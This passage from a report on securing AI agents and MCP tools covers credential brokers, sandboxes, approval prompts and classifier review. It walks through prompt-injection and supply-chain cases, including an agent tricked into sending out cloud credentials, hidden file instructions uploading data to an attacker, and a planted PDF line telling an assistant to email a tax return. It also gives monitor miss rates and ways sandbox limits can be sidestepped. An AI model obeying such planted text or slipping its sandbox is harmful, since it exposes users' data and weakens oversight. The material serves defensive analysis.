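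The second proposal is stronger because it fixes the whole command, including its arguments. Cantina recommends a version of it for individual products, in which the user picks a server from an approved catalogue and the product looks up the command. As a default in the SDKs, the proposal could have prevented the attacks that put a new command in a web form. It would also hinder developers who run their own unfinished servers, so they would need a way to switch it off. A product's users would be protected only once it adopted the new SDK version, not "instantly" as OX says.

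The weakest part of OX's case is its estimate of the problem's scale, which cites 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. Patch Day Alert calls the download figure plausible but unverified, and says automated systems inflate it. More importantly, the download count doesn't separate programs that let untrusted users supply the stdio command from those that use a fixed command, which aren't open to these attacks. Smimite, in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, also finds the technical result narrower than the headline.

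### What registries and package checks can establish

Even a host that runs only approved commands has to get the server program from somewhere. OX submitted a harmless test entry to 11 MCP registries, the directories where people look for servers. Nine accepted it, so most evidently did little to screen submissions. The test doesn't show how many malicious entries the registries contain.

OX advises users to install only from verified sources, such as the GitHub MCP Registry. A registry that verifies publishers could have shown users that `postmark-mcp` didn't come from Postmark. Verification helps against impostors who use a known name, but it is less useful for a server by an unknown developer, whose identity may be genuine and still give the user no information about the code. A review at the time of listing is also limited, because the early versions of `postmark-mcp` would presumably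 have passed one.

Red Hat wants developers to sign MCP components. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key released this exact version and that nobody has altered it since. Checking signatures would reveal if an intruder had replaced a package on the download site. It would not have caught version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp, because the publisher could have signed that version as easily as the earlier ones.

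Red Hat also recommends automatically checking the components a server depends on for known flaws. Such checks would flag an old copy of mcp-remote today, but they could not have flagged postmark-mcp until somebody had reported it. OSV is a public database that these tools can use, and its entry for postmark-mcp, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), dates from 26 September 2025.

Cantina's advice to pin versions would have worked better against the postmark-mcp backdoor than against the mcp-remote flaw. Pinning means the configuration names one exact version, so the host doesn't silently pick up a newer one. A user who had pinned an early version of postmark-mcp would have escaped the backdoor, but one who had pinned mcp-remote at 0.1.15 would keep its flaw until they noticed the advisory and changed the version number.

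## How can an agent run code without holding the user's credentials?

The PDF reader runs code that a developer wrote in advance. Many assistants now also work as agents, carrying out a task over many steps, and they often write new code and run it immediately. That code can read any key or token in the environment where it runs. The usual protection is to keep credentials out of that environment. A separate program, the broker, holds them and attaches them only to requests it permits.

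### Fixed operations, commands and programs that call tools

The `read_document` tool performs a fixed operation, which the server's developer could test before release.

A command tool runs whatever commands the model writes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has one for shell commands, which developers type to start programs and move files. The tool takes free text as input, so its description doesn't limit what a call can do.

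An agent can also write a program that itself calls MCP tools. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure for other companies, published a design for this in September 2025. As Varda and Pai explain in *Code Mode*, the host converts each tool description into a function in a programming language, then gives the model a single tool that runs code. To find out when the user's leases end, the model might write this:

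```js
const docs = await files.list_documents({ folder: "home" });
for (const doc of docs) {
  if (doc.name.includes("lease")) {
    const text = await files.read_document({ path: doc.path });
    console.log(doc.name, text.match(/ends on .+/)?.[0]);
  }
}
```

The program may read dozens of documents, but the model receives only the lines that `console.log` prints. With ordinary tool calls, the full text of every lease would pass through the model.

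The main attraction is lower token use (tokens here are the fragments of text a model processes, not access tokens). In November 2025 Anthropic gave an example in which the agent loaded only the tool definitions it needed, which cut use from 150,000 tokens to 2,000. A later *Code Mode* post by Carey describes a Cloudflare server that covers more than 2,500 operations with two tools. Their descriptions take up about 1,000 tokens, compared with 1.17 million if each operation were a separate tool.

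Both comparisons assume that the alternative is to load every definition at once. The alternative in Carey's comparison would not have fitted in the context window of the leading models of the time, so nobody could have used it. A person with three small servers will save far less, and some hosts already search for relevant tools before loading them. Even so, the method is now used beyond experiments. Cloudflare's *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026) says it is on by default in all of the company's portals, which give an agent one address for many MCP servers, although a client still has to request it when connecting.

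### One approval for many calls

A host that prompts the user for approval before every tool call would do so for each lease. If the model writes a program instead, the user may approve it once, before anyone knows how many documents it will open. To judge the program properly, the user would have to read the code and predict what it will do with data that neither the user nor the model has seen.

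The host can still check a program's calls if they pass through it. In Varda and Pai's design, the program runs in a sandbox without internet access, and every function call goes to a supervisor outside the sandbox, which forwards it to the right MCP server. The supervisor could let the program read documents freely but pause it for confirmation before it sends an e-mail.

When the MCP server runs the program, the host can no longer stop individual operations, because it forwards only one call containing the program. The server and the access token have to limit the operations instead. Cloudflare's *Code Mode MCP server patterns* describes servers of this kind, which offer code execution as their tool so that the client doesn't need its own sandbox. On Carey's server, the user selects permissions when connecting, and the server narrows the token to that selection.

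Keeping data out of the model helps protect privacy. In Anthropic's example, a program copies customers' e-mail addresses from a spreadsheet to a sales database without showing them to the model, so the model can't include them in its calls to other servers. The program could still send them to those servers itself, so the supervisor needs rules about which data may go where.

### A secret beside the code

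Any code in a program can read a token stored in the program's environment variables. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes this problem in the company's hosted service for long-running agents. At first, the code that Claude wrote ran in the same container (an isolated environment on a server) as the service's credentials. An attacker using prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment. The attacker could then use the tokens found there to start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work.

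Anthropic moved the tokens to where the code can't reach them, rather than rely on narrower permissions. Narrower permissions would have reduced the damage, but setting them means guessing what a model can't do with a limited token, and that guess becomes less safe as models improve.

An agent that can read the user's credentials can be tricked into leaking them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 test in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. Among ordinary set-up steps, the prompt told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts, though all 25 used the same prompt, so this isn't a general success rate. Because the instruction came from the user, the company's filters had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits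 on file access and network connections would have stopped the attack.

### File limits, network limits and the broker

Claude Code's optional sandbox for shell commands has all three parts of the protective design. Anthropic's documentation describes them in detail.

The operating system enforces the file limits. By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. But it can read almost the entire computer, including credential files, so the user has to list the files to hide. The sandbox also protects the files Claude Code loads its settings from, because a command that could change them could give itself more permissions or add an MCP server that runs outside the sandbox.

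To limit network access, the sandbox removes the command's direct connection and routes its traffic through a proxy, a relay outside the sandbox. The proxy checks each destination against a list of approved domains, which starts empty. When a command needs a domain that isn't on the list, Claude Code normally asks the user or, in automatic mode, a second model that reviews actions.

The broker is an optional addition to that proxy. The user marks a credential as masked and names the sites that may receive it. Commands then get a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real value in requests to those sites. If the code prints the placeholder or sends it to any other site, the credential isn't exposed. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to make the replacement. On macOS, masking works for environment variables but not for files, which the sandbox blocks instead.

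Other systems place the broker elsewhere. Cloudflare's supervisor adds the access token to each MCP call after the call leaves the sandbox. Anthropic's hosted agents call MCP tools through a proxy that looks up the user's OAuth tokens in a separate vault. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* also says that the cloud company Vercel offers sandboxes whose firewall inserts credentials at the edge of the network.

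An MCP server can also be the broker. Anthropic's deployment guide suggests running a server outside the sandbox that accepts commands from the agent and makes the authenticated requests itself. This avoids decrypting traffic, but somebody has to write a tool for each service. A decrypting proxy works with most web services as they are, but requires more work on certificates.

### A push to one branch

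Suppose a developer wants an agent to fix the login page of a project on GitHub. The agent should be able to push (upload) its changes to `fix-login`, a branch (parallel version) of the project, but not to `main`, the branch that customers use. The developer's own GitHub token allows pushes to both branches.

Claude Code can run such a task on Anthropic's computers. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) and the current documentation describe this sequence:

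1. The service starts a fresh virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and copies the repository into it. Anthropic keeps the developer's GitHub credentials encrypted on its servers, outside the machine.
2. Git, the program that manages the repository, receives a limited credential for Anthropic's GitHub proxy.
3. The agent makes its changes and runs `git push origin fix-login`.
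4. The proxy verifies the limited credential and checks that the push goes to the session's current branch.
5. The proxy replaces the limited credential with the real token and forwards the push to GitHub.

If the code tries to push to `main` from this session, the proxy rejects the push at step 4. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, GitHub API requests can reach only the repositories attached to the session.

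Only the proxy enforces the branch limit, because the token GitHub receives is valid for both branches. A mistake in the proxy could therefore let the agent do anything the token permits. The developer can add a second safeguard by configuring GitHub to reject direct pushes to `main`.

The arrangement also covers only GitHub. The service has no store for other secrets, such as database passwords, so an agent that needs one has to get it some other way. Anthropic tells developers not to put keys in environment variables, because any command can read them.

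NVIDIA's OpenShell sandbox instead limits which web requests an agent can make. In NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent*, the default policy blocks the agent's first push. The user then writes a policy for a single repository, and the second push succeeds. The rules match a request's web address, which is the same for every branch, so the agent can also push to `main`. The example policy also permits every kind of request to the repository through GitHub's main API, which allows much more than pushing.

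In the tutorial, the user pastes their GitHub token into the conversation, so the agent holds it even though the proxy restricts its use. NVIDIA mentions automatic credential injection as a next step.

### Why each limit needs the other

Limiting only file access still lets the agent's code send out anything it can read. In Claude Code's default set-up, that may include login keys for other computers. Hiding those files helps, but the code still needs to read the project, which may also be confidential.

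If a sandbox limits only network access, the code inside it can still change files that other programs trust. For example, it might alter a start-up file, which would then run outside the sandbox with the user's full network access the next time the user opens a terminal. Anthropic's documentation warns about this for users who switch off the file limits but keep the approved-domain list.

The two limits also apply only inside the shell sandbox. Claude Code's built-in file tools, its hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) and local MCP servers all run outside it, so the PDF reader would keep its full access to the laptop. To confine everything together, the user has to run Claude Code itself in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program.

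The shell sandbox is off by default. If it is turned on but can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it, unless the user has set Claude Code to stop instead. Claude can also ask to repeat a failed command outside the sandbox, and if an existing rule already allows the command, the repeat runs without a prompt. Administrators can block both ways of running commands unsandboxed.

### Published failures

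Anthropic has disclosed several ways in which its own limits failed:

| Product | What was missing | Consequence | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, reports from mid-2025 to January 2026 | It read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder | A command in a downloaded project could run as soon as the user opened it | Claude Code waits for the user's answer before reading the settings |
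| Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work | The proxy checked the destination but not whose account would receive the data | Instructions hidden in a file could make Claude upload the user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account | The proxy accepts only the session's own credential |
| Claude Code before version 2.1.284 | The proxy approved a domain name without checking where it led | An approved name could lead to services on the user's own machine | The proxy refuses names that lead only to local addresses |
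| Claude Code before version 2.1.285 | A project's settings could override the user's ban on repeating commands outside the sandbox | A downloaded project could make such repeats possible again | The user's ban takes priority |

In the Cowork case, the virtual machine worked as designed. The approved list included the address of Anthropic's service, which the agent needs to function, but that address also accepts file uploads to any customer's account. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) concludes that approving a domain grants access to every function available there.

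Anthropic observes that its own newer code failed, while the established components it surrounded, such as the virtual machine software, did not. The table fits that account, but it includes only failures that Anthropic chose to report. InfoQ's article retells Anthropic's post without testing the products. Neither the post nor the article gives a failure rate or a comparison with other vendors.

### Harm within the permitted access

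The GitHub proxy checks where a push goes, but it can't determine whether the code is safe. An agent following a planted instruction could add a security flaw to `fix-login`, and the proxy would still attach the token. A colleague might notice the flaw before merging the branch into `main`, but if the company automatically publishes whatever is pushed to `fix-login`, the flaw could do damage before then.

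A broker for the user's mail account has the same weakness. It keeps the mail token secret, but if it allows the agent to send messages, the agent can send the lease to the wrong person. A stricter broker could limit the recipients or the number of messages, but to write each rule, someone has to decide in advance what the task requires.

The approved-domain list also leaves gaps. The agent can send data to any domain on the list, so a broad entry such as `github.com` can let data leak out. By default, Claude Code's proxy relies on the domain name the program supplies and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that code might use this to reach sites that aren't on the list. A proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic gives stronger protection, but it can read everything the agent sends.

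### What isolation costs

Sandboxes differ in how quickly they start and how completely they isolate code from the machine. Several share the machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could let code escape the sandbox.

| Method | Time and overhead | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate, a small JavaScript environment | A few milliseconds and a few megabytes | Cloudflare's version has no file system or shell |
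| Operating-system sandbox | Little delay | Shares the kernel; some developer tools fail |
| Container | A short start-up | Shares the kernel; needs configuration |
| Container with gVisor, which intercepts requests to the kernel | Extra work on those requests | Slower for some tasks |
| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | Under 125 milliseconds and 5 megabytes | Its own control software can have flaws |
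| Full virtual machine on a desktop | A complete system start | Harder to maintain and monitor |

Cowork's history illustrates the last row. Anthropic first put the whole agent inside the virtual machine, and any failure at start-up made the product unusable. It then moved the agent's control program outside and left only code execution inside. Local MCP servers also moved out, partly because some need to work with other programs on the computer, and they now run like any other software the user installs. Companies also found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, and the activity logs Anthropic offers instead are available only after the event.

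Separating the control program from the container can also make an agent faster. When Anthropic did this in its hosted service, sessions no longer had to wait for a container they might not need. The median wait for the first output fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by over 90%.

Precise limits take more effort to set up. NVIDIA's full example policy for access to one repository is 145 lines long, mostly copied from the default. The tutorial suggests having a coding agent outside the sandbox draft the changes, but the user then has to check that the draft doesn't allow too much. Every machine that uses a decrypting proxy needs the proxy's certificate. Some requests to Amazon's cloud carry signatures that Claude Code's proxy can't recompute, so they fail if the agent has only the placeholder credential.

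Claude Code's sandbox also breaks some everyday tools. Docker, which runs containers, doesn't work inside it. Most database programs can't connect even to an approved address, because they don't use the proxy. On macOS, Git can't push over SSH, a common type of encrypted connection, and has to use HTTPS instead.

For tools like these, Claude Code lets the user list commands that run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access and no file or network limits. If a listed command reads its instructions from a file in the project folder, as some Docker commands do, Claude can edit that file from inside the sandbox and then run the command outside it.

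## What does the user agree to when a tool is called?

Local MCP servers usually run outside any sandbox, so the last check before a call is often a prompt asking the user to approve it. Depending on the client, approval may cover one call whose inputs the user has seen, every later call to the same tool, or everything the agent does in that session.

### What the specification recommends

The Model Context Protocol specification says that a person SHOULD always be able to deny a tool call, but it doesn't mandate any particular user interface. It also recommends that applications:

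- make clear which tools the model can use;
- show a visible sign when a tool runs;
- ask for confirmation, in particular before sensitive operations;
- show the user a tool's inputs before sending them to the server.

The last recommendation gives the user a chance to notice when the model copies private data from one server into a call to another.

The specification doesn't define a "sensitive" operation, so each client's developer decides which operations need a confirmation prompt. The developer of an agent that works overnight can leave these prompts out.

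### How clients ask, remember and skip

Claude Code has several permission modes. In manual mode, it asks before it runs commands or changes files, and the user can choose "don't ask again" or write rules for what to allow. In bypass mode, it doesn't ask. In auto mode, a second model called a classifier reviews actions in the user's place. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that new interactive sessions have started in auto mode on every plan since version 2.1.283. If a downloaded project's settings file specifies bypass mode, the session starts in manual mode instead.

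According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, auto mode lets Claude read files, and edit those inside the project folder, without a check, partly because developers can review the edits later. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools unless a narrow rule set by the user already allows them. Auto mode suspends broader rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

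When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running unattended, it stops instead.

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action that had a permission setting, and they found no way to approve actions in advance or turn the prompts off. They couldn't set any browser permissions in ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asked for approval by default but also appeared to use a model to review some actions.

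| Client | Usual behaviour | What the user can settle in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, late 2026 | A model reviews the riskier actions | Allow rules, "don't ask again", bypass mode |
| Codex, mid-2026 | Asks the user | Review by a model, or full access without review |
| ChatGPT chat, mid-2026 | Asks the user every time | Nothing that Michael and Roesner could find |

Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents tend towards two extremes, in which users either answer a great many prompts or hand the decision to a model whose judgement they can't inspect.

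A remembered approval can be narrower than "don't ask again". In the ConLeash system, described in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), an approval of an MCP call applies to later calls only within set bounds. A user might let `read_document` open anything in the `home` folder and still get a prompt when the model tries to open a file in the `work` folder. In the paper's user study, 16 people tried two interfaces on six tasks, four of which included a request beyond the agreed bounds. A study of that size can reveal problems with an interface, but it is too small to show how often people would make mistakes with it.

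### Labels that tell the client what a tool does

To decide when to ask, a client needs some idea of what a tool does. Since March 2025, servers have been able to attach four labels, called annotations, to each tool. The Model Context Protocol blog gives their defaults and an example of how a client could use each one:

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
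| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't change anything | False | Skip the prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may delete or overwrite things | True | Warn the user first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same inputs is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside parties, such as websites | True | Treat its output with suspicion |

The defaults are the most cautious values, so if the developer of the file server doesn't annotate `read_document`, a client should treat it as a tool that might delete files and contact outside parties. In practice, many servers have no annotations, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

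The labels come from the server they describe. A hostile server can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only, and a client that relies on the label will skip the prompt that might have prevented the deletion. Clients MUST therefore treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. According to the blog, most clients treat a server as trusted once the user has installed it. By that standard, they would have trusted the fake `postmark-mcp` server, which stole e-mail from users who had installed it.

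In March 2026, no MCP client showed annotations in its approval prompts or let users filter tools by them. The nearest equivalent was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had turned on.

### Richer labels and dishonest servers

The post lists five proposals for new annotations or closely related features. One, written jointly by GitHub and OpenAI, would describe how trustworthy and sensitive data is. Others include `secretHint` and `unsafeOutputHint`. A group set up in April 2026 reviews the proposals together, but under Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* it can only make recommendations. The group is also considering labels that can change between calls. These would suit a tool that reads a file in one call and deletes it in another, since a fixed label has to describe the worst case.

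When the first annotations were under review, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers raised the main objection by asking how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. Adding more annotations doesn't solve this problem, because a server that gives a false annotation about deleting files can just as easily give one about handling secrets. The blog acknowledges this and recommends network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee.

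The objection is strongest against labels that mark a tool as safe. A client can safely act on a warning from any server, because a false warning only leads to an unnecessary prompt, but it needs to trust the server before it skips a prompt. Richer labels would therefore be most useful to a company that runs its own servers. The company's client could, for example, become stricter for the rest of a session after a tool has read private mail.

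A client could also work out for itself what each tool does. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a program that sits between the client and the server and uses a model to classify tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. In simulations where the user had banned a whole category, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. It also relies on names and descriptions that the server supplies, and Yan didn't test it with deceptive ones.

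### When the server asks for confirmation

The host can show only what it knows before the call. Suppose the user asks the assistant to clear out old leases, and the model calls the file server's delete tool on the folder `home/old-leases`. The host can display the folder's name. The server knows that the folder contains 14 files and that two of them are shared with another tenant. Instead of deleting them straight away, it can reply like this (simplified):

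```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
    "confirm_delete": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
        "mode": "form",
        "message": "Permanently delete 14 files? Two are shared with another tenant.",
        "requestedSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "confirm": { "type": "boolean" } },
          "required": ["confirm"]
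        }
      }
    }
  },
  "requestState": "k83Vx0"
}
```

The value `input_required` tells the client that the server needs an answer before it can finish the call. The client then proceeds as follows:

1. It shows the user the question.
2. It sends the original call again with a new `id`. It puts the user's answer in `inputResponses` and includes the `requestState` value it received.
3. The server reads the answer and either deletes the files or stops.

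Before July 2026, the server sent its question to the client as a separate request. This changed when the Model Context Protocol became stateless.

The second call is a new request, so a well-designed server checks that the files it is about to delete are the same 14 the user agreed to delete. Someone may have added a fifteenth file in the meantime, or the inputs may have changed.

This kind of confirmation helps when the model acts too soon or misinterprets the user's request. It doesn't protect against a hostile server, which can delete the files without asking. An honest server can't verify that a person answered, because the client could have filled in the form automatically.

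### When something changes after approval

In *CVE-2025-54136*, Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) of the security company Check Point report that the code editor Cursor asked users about each MCP server only once. Cursor then remembered the server by its name in the configuration file and didn't check whether the command under that name had changed.

Developers often share this file as part of a project. Someone with permission to change the project could add a harmless entry, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command. Cursor would run the new command on the colleague's computer without a prompt, and again each time the colleague opened the project.

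Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3, released on 29 July. Any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggers a new prompt. Cursor's advisory rated the flaw 7.2 out of 10, according to The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025), while Intruder's *CVE-2025-54136* lists a score of 8.8. An attacker needed write access either to a shared project with a server the victim had already approved, or to files on the victim's machine. Tenable says nobody exploited the flaw before its disclosure.

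The fix ties the approval to the text of the command, which stays the same even if an update makes a package it downloads malicious, as happened with `postmark-mcp`. The operator of a remote server can change its tools without changing anything on the user's machine. Servers that support change notifications SHOULD notify subscribed clients when their tool list changes, but the operator of a hostile server has no reason to implement this.

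*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes signed and versioned tool definitions. The provider signs the name, description, input format and required permissions of each tool. The client checks the signature and, when the user approves the tool, stores the version number with a fingerprint of the definition. The client asks for approval again if the version number goes up, or the fingerprint changes while the version stays the same.

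A client could detect a changed description just by comparing fingerprints, without any help from the server. The signature also proves who published the definition but, as with signed packages, it does not prove that the publisher is honest.

The proposal is weaker against changes in the server's code. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool that starts uploading financial documents some weeks after the user approved it, with no change to its name or version. They propose including a fingerprint of the formal description of the server's interface in the signed definition. The fingerprint would catch a change in what the tool accepts or returns, but a provider could add the uploads without changing either.

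ETDI would also take a lot of work to adopt. Providers would have to manage signing keys, clients would have to add new checks, and most users wouldn't benefit until both supported the scheme. The July 2026 list of protocol changes includes nothing like it.

Every new version would also bring another prompt, which people may not read. In *Anumati*, Kadaboina (2026) recalls building a system at a consumer technology company that blocked users until they accepted each new version of its terms. The median user spent less than four seconds on the screen. This is one developer's recollection about legal terms, but people would probably give updates to a familiar tool no more attention.

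### How often people say yes

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't approve everything. But they may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, and such rejections reveal little about how they judge risk.

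Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and didn't know which behaviour the study measured. In each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

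The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since the post announces a product that replaces manual approval. Still, 13.6% is so far from an acceptable rate that only a very large bias could account for the gap. The decline over a session also fits what security researchers have long found with repeated warnings.

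Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Almost half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 61.7% said they would never grant access to sensitive data. These answers are self-reported, and the researchers recruited participants partly through their own contacts. The testers' behaviour suggests that the true share of careful readers is lower.

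*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't give enough information to judge the request (some reports involved both). One prompt showed an ordinary command to run a set-up script, but the harmful code was inside the script. The reports show how approval fails, but not how often, because nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

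### What automatic review catches

In the tester experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that people had approved. People stopped only 6 of the commands that auto mode let through, so requiring both approvals would have raised the total only to 943.

Those commands were clearly dangerous. Anthropic's engineering post on auto mode reports results for an earlier version on harder cases:

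| Test set | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Missed 5.7% |

The middle row is the most relevant to ordinary use but the least certain. It has only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The cases also come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they don't include harm that nobody noticed.

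In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For instance, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's history. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could sway the classifier towards approval, and the tools' results because they might contain planted instructions.

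Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that an independent test on 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios found a miss rate of 81%.

Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples, it missed 12% of them before the changes and 7% after. Anthropic warns against expecting the same rate in real use. Anthropic also commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even without the extra safeguards, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models, so there were very few successful attacks for auto mode to prevent.

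Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in each one. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The comparison also leaves out unflagged sessions.

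The evidence supports auto mode over approving requests out of habit or using bypass mode. It doesn't show that auto mode is better than reading each request carefully. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "arguably a regression" for people who do that, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### What makes a prompt work

An approval prompt can fail even when the user reads it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt that shows only this step gives the user no reason to refuse.

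The researchers had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests. Each person saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| The prompt shows | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The inputs, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
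| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it better may have helped further, but the study was too small to rule out no effect. The volunteers also saw far more unsafe requests than a normal user would, which may have kept them alert, and 12 decisions are too few to produce the fatigue seen in Anthropic's experiment. The facts in the prompts were always correct, but a real product would have to get them from the researchers' monitoring software, which detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test.

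A clearer display can also mislead users. Hossain and colleagues cite *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), in which an interface helped people find an agent's errors faster but also made them more confident when they were wrong. One of its experiments had only 12 participants, all employees of one large technology company.

### Fewer prompts or a prompt for every call

In a study of 113 people who don't work in software, Yan compared three ways of supervising an agent. Everyone supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, for example by reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

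| Method | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model decides which actions need approval | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

In the second group, the model sent all seven unrequested actions to the user and removed eight harmless prompts. People in this group refused no more of the unrequested actions than people who saw every prompt. Showing people fewer prompts evidently isn't enough to make them judge the rest better, at least in a session too short to cause much fatigue.

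The third group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent tried to act, and they usually approved the action then. People in this group had approved, when asked, 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. The study doesn't establish why this group approved more often. Its rules were broad, nothing real was at stake, and Yan recruited some of the group later than the others. "Never" worked when people chose it, but it also blocked 11 actions the task required.

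A prompt for every call did best in this comparison, and it shows the user actions that a classifier would have wrongly let through. But these users answered only 18 prompts, whereas Anthropic says developers may face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. 100 well-informed decisions would take about 55 minutes at Hossain and colleagues' median of 33.2 seconds each. Few people would spend that long, and Anthropic's testers had largely stopped refusing dangerous commands after 50 prompts.

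Informative prompts are therefore practical only if there are few of them, so something else has to handle the routine calls. In Anthropic's internal tests, sandboxing shell commands cut the number of prompts by 84%, which would reduce those 100 decisions to 16 and the 55 minutes to about nine. This doesn't show that people read the remaining prompts more carefully. The reduction also may not apply to MCP tools, because MCP servers run outside Anthropic's shell sandbox.

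On this evidence, it is better to let reversible actions run within enforced limits and to ask the user before the agent deletes something for good, spends money or sends data to someone new. Each prompt should show the exact inputs, the user's original instruction and the likely consequence. A fixed rule should block actions the user would never want, because people often approve them when asked.

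Companies can test whether their employees review requests carefully before approving them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long reviewers take and how often they reject or edit a request. It also suggests inserting harmless but incorrect proposals, which the system blocks before they take effect, to see whether reviewers notice. If reviewers approve everything as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the company's policy specifies.

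## Why can an agent with valid access still do what nobody wanted?

An access token contains nothing about what the user asked for. If the model makes a call the user never wanted and no approval prompt stops it, the server usually has no grounds to refuse.

### What the server can check

Suppose a stranger sends the user a PDF about the flat, and the user saves it on the file server with their other documents. The last page contains text addressed to AI assistants, telling them to send the user's tax return to an outside address. The user asks for a summary of the PDF, and the model follows the planted text as well:

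| Call | Did the user want it? | What the authorisation checks find |
|---|---|---|
| Read the PDF | Yes | A genuine, current token for this server with `files:read` |
| Read the tax return | No | The same token, equally valid |
| E-mail the tax return | No | A genuine mail token that allows sending |

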